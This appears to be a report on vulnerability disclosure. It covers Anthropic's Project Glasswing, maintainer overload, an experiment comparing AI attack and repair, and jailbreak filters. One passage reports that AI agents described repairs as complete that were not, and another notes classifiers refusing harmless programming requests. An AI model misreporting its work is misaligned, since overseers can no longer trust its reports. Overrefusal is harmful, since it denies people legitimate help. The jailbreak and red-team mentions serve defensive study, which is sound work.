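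The finder could postpone the date if someone is doing specific work that publication would undermine. If a vendor is testing a filter and expects to release it on 20 May, waiting three more weeks is sensible. A vendor's statement that it is continuing its research is not enough reason to wait, since the research could take ten years. The finder should bring the date forward if attackers start using the method or another team reports it. The examples need a separate review date, perhaps at the end of July, when the finder can check whether other people have published similar ones.

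## Helping defenders act on the warning

People can protect themselves after a warning only if they have the means to act on it, and a finder can often supply some of those means with the report. These means, called defensive capacity, are people, tools, money and authority, and they are easier to check one at a time.

| Part | Sign that it is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone assigned to the problem | Nobody can name the person who will handle the report | GNOME, whose security tracker planned to stop with no successor |
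| A workable measure | The advice amounts to "be careful" | Prompt injection, where defences reduce attacks without ending them |
| Money | A measure exists, but buyers choose the cheaper product | Patented keys, which added 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a door |
| A way to reach the people exposed | The maker does not know who uses the product | libheif, which many companies run without knowing it |

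A finder can check for all four by asking the vendor who will handle the report, what users should do this week, who will pay for the response and how the advice will reach users. An answer such as "the community will look at it" usually means that nobody is assigned. With funding, a vendor can hire somebody and send notices, but it can't offer users a protective measure that doesn't exist yet.

### Project Glasswing

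In April 2026 Anthropic had an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit serious flaws in almost any software, a problem with no ready fix. It kept the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic widened the programme in steps. At first, the partners' agreements kept their findings confidential, which Anthropic says the partners had asked for. In May it let them share findings with other companies, governments and the press, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. In October it merged the programme into a scheme with three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its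 most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first level. The least restricted level is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets these organisations with the US government.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. A later survey of partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only a limited number of partners took part in the survey. That estimate is doubtful if the partners with the most to report were also the most likely to answer. CNA gives the number of flaws found but not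 the number fixed, though some partners did fix theirs. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The May figures below come from Anthropic's first public count and from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them*. The November figures come from Anthropic's latest count.

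| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number reported includes findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

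In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within their 90-day window, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people making repairs were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, which were all more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, only about 40 percent of the flaws would have been fixed. The figure is approximate because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

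Companies repairing their own code did much better than open-source projects. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to assign their own engineers, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

### Doubts about the restriction

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier questioned whether Anthropic needed to keep Mythos from the public. He pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, and that a company called Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He suspected a commercial motive, because Mythos was expensive to run and hinting at dangerous abilities could raise Anthropic's valuation.

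Aisle's result is the weaker evidence, since it is easier to find a flaw that somebody has already described. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more serious because it means the partners' advantage over everyone else lasted weeks rather than years. A few weeks can still help a company like Mozilla, which has engineers ready to write the fixes, but they are of little use to a volunteer who has not yet opened the report.

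Another complaint was that the programme favoured large organisations. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that open models and tools give all defenders abilities that would otherwise belong to a few well-resourced bodies. It says an open community can share the work of detecting flaws, verifying them, coordinating the response and spreading patches, whereas with closed software a single company must do it all. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and attackers can download the same models. But its complaint about access was fair in April, and the October scheme only partly addresses it. A capable newcomer with no record of reported flaws may still be refused, as may happen with vetted access to protein-screening data.

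In June, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had launched its public list of hashes in May, but the list gives details of a flaw only after the disclosure period ends.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks attacks, has used that list to argue that the project is failing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the 93,450 published in 2026 up to 9 November. Attackers had used two of them. This is a useful check on the alarm in April, but it can't show whether the restriction was necessary, because attacks would be rare either if the flaws were unattractive to attackers or if defenders fixed the dangerous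 ones first.

Garrity also compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. His 217 includes only the entries that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed, although Anthropic reported 629 patches on the same day. Most of the 37,966 findings were possible flaws that nobody had checked or sent to a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them.

He probably also misread the rise in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Findings that match a flaw somebody else had already reported are counted as "withdrawn", along with retracted and edited ones, and that category grew only from 245 to 419. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic had overcounted, not that other people had found the same flaws.

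### The load on maintainers

A maintainer has to check a report before fixing anything. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects, estimates that each report may take hours to days to evaluate. At half a day each, the 5,087 reports from Anthropic would take one person about eleven working years, and Anthropic is only one of many senders. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

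Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a vulnerability. CNCF gives the example of software that already requires full control of the computer to run. An attacker gains nothing by using it to do something that requires full control, so a report of this behaviour may be accurate without describing a vulnerability.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 of the 34 he had examined were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. VulnCheck reported that he had not yet decided on the other nine, so he had rejected about three quarters of the 25 he had decided on.

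This may not conflict with the 94.2 percent of findings that outside firms confirmed, because VulnCheck links the curl reports to a different route, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which opened on 8 October. Maintainers can ask it to scan their project, and they check the results themselves. The 94.2 percent also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so a confirmed finding can still waste a maintainer's time.

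Anthropic introduced the scanner because it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and was, in its words, "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. That is reasonable for projects with paid staff, who may prefer to see everything early, but it moves the slowest part of the work from a wealthy company to volunteers' spare time when a project has no paid staff. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the shorter deadlines starting in January will not apply to findings that no human has reviewed. This spares maintainers some pressure, but it also means that an ignored report has no fixed publication date.

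### Whether AI repairs as well as it attacks

If AI systems could write reliable patches, they might relieve the people who are now overloaded. Heldt and colleagues tested this directly in an October 2026 experiment. They used five environments, built mostly around flaws that were not yet public. In each one, an agent had three hours either to write a working attack or to write a repair that stopped the attack and kept the program working. The researchers' own test programs, rather than another AI model, scored each attempt from 0 to 1. These are the averages across seven AI systems.

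| Environment | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Systems varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.04 for attack and the same 0.22 for repair. In a separate set of cryptography tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores.

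The researchers also ran three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of them and repaired 178. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, successfully attacked 161 and repaired 175. The older model looks better for defenders only because it failed at many more attacks, and it repaired slightly fewer flaws than GPT-5.5. Anyone who uses the gap between attack and repair to decide whether to release a model should look at both counts.

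In another part of the experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns on the same software. After the defender had changed the code, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. This is weaker evidence against the repairs than it seems, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to say what had happened. The rounds also continued the same sessions, so they are not 117 separate trials. But the attacker could read each patch, as a real attacker can with open-source software, and in at least one round it used the patch to get past a repair that had stopped the original attack.

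Agents also overstated their work. Of the 12 repairs to the nonpublic flaws that agents described as complete, 9 received less than full marks.

Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, so the results may not hold for other software. Attack and repair were scored by different rules, so a score of 0.3 for one is not equivalent to 0.3 for the other. The researchers are withholding the code and the attacks until the flaws are fixed, and outsiders need their permission to repeat the tests. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that finds a flaw can be trusted to fix it.

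### Filters built from published jailbreaks

Publication has led to better defences when one organisation had everything it needed to respond. A developer that hosts its own AI model has the money and staff to handle jailbreaks, can train a classifier to block them, and can reach every user by changing its own servers. Published attacks help it build these defences. For example, Peng and colleagues built their rapid-response filters from six jailbreak strategies that were already public.

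Developers also pay people to attack their products before release. The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* describes a programme that gave participants early access to new safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The programme focused on weapons and cyberattacks. Developers can use the attacks that participants find to strengthen the defence before releasing the product to the public.

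This arrangement allowed a quick response after Amazon's researchers got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June. Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks, whereas many open-source flaws reported in May had no patch by November. But people had more harmless programming requests refused. A classifier also has to check many ordinary requests to catch a few bad ones, and the developer pays for that computing. Anthropic's October scheme gives vetted security teams models with fewer safeguards, which reduces refusals for them but not for everyone else.

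Filters have not ended jailbreaks. Amazon's method worked on a model released with strong classifiers, and OpenAI has been paying people to look for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. But the developers can respond quickly to each new jailbreak, which the maintainers of a free software library often cannot do when a flaw is found. Their fixes protect the hosted model but not downloaded copies.

### What a publisher can attach

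A finder cannot create an entire security team, but can often supply one missing part. The best choice depends on which part is missing.

| Measure | What it supplies | What to check a year later |
|---|---|---|
| A patch or test with the report | A workable measure | How many reports led to a fix, and how many fixes a later attack defeated |
| A benchmark | A way to compare measures | Whether products also resist attacks that the benchmark's makers kept private |
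| Paid help for maintainers | Someone assigned | Whether funded projects fix reports faster than similar unfunded ones |
| Early access for defenders | Tools and time | How many flaws they fixed before attackers had similar tools |
| Safe default settings | Protection for people who never read the notice | How many installations use the safe setting |

A critic cited by a reader of Schneier's blog asked why Anthropic did not always send a patch with its reports, and the company has since promised to do so where it can. After the October experiment, though, a maintainer would be right to distrust a patch that only an AI has checked. A good test may be worth more. It should fail on the vulnerable version, pass on the repaired one and fail on a version that no longer works. In one of Heldt and colleagues' tasks, seven of 41 checks passed on software that the researchers had deliberately broken,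 although a separate check caught the fault. Because a test that triggers the flaw is close to a working attack, it should stay in the private report until users have the fix.

Benchmarks have helped buyers compare products' resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic has supported two other benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but these measure how well models attack, so they are more useful to a laboratory deciding whether to release a model than to a maintainer. Public benchmarks lose their value when later models learn the answers in training. Heldt and colleagues avoid this by keeping their tasks private and inviting researchers to apply for access, but this makes their results harder to check.

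Grants can pay for the help that maintainers most often complain they lack. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and technology companies to help maintainers check and fix reports. The Atlantic Council called such commitments "a genuine start". Divided equally among the 680 projects that Anthropic has contacted, the money would come to about $18,000 each, enough for a few months of part-time work. Other projects are also eligible, so the real amount per project could be much smaller. It is too early to say how many fixes the money has produced. A fair check would compare funded projects with similar ones that applied but received nothing, because better-organised projects are probably more likely to get grants.

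The evidence for early access is strong when the recipient has engineers, as Mozilla did, but weak otherwise. A finder with a new method for discovering flaws could therefore offer it first to organisations that can fix what they find, and send volunteers fewer reports, with more help on each.

Safe defaults protect people who take no action. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, an extra step at login and detailed logs, since these protect a network even if a patch arrives late. These measures matter most for the systems Schneier worries about, which either can't be patched or don't get patched. The best evidence that safe defaults work is the decline of SQL injection, though new defaults often do nothing for old installations. A finder usually has to persuade the vendor to change a default, so it is worth asking for the change in the first report.

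Whoever does the one-year check should decide beforehand what to count. On 2 November, Garrity's method showed that under 1 percent of Glasswing's flaws had been fixed, while Anthropic's figures showed that 12 percent of the flaws it had reported had been fixed. Neither percentage measures how many users had installed the patches.
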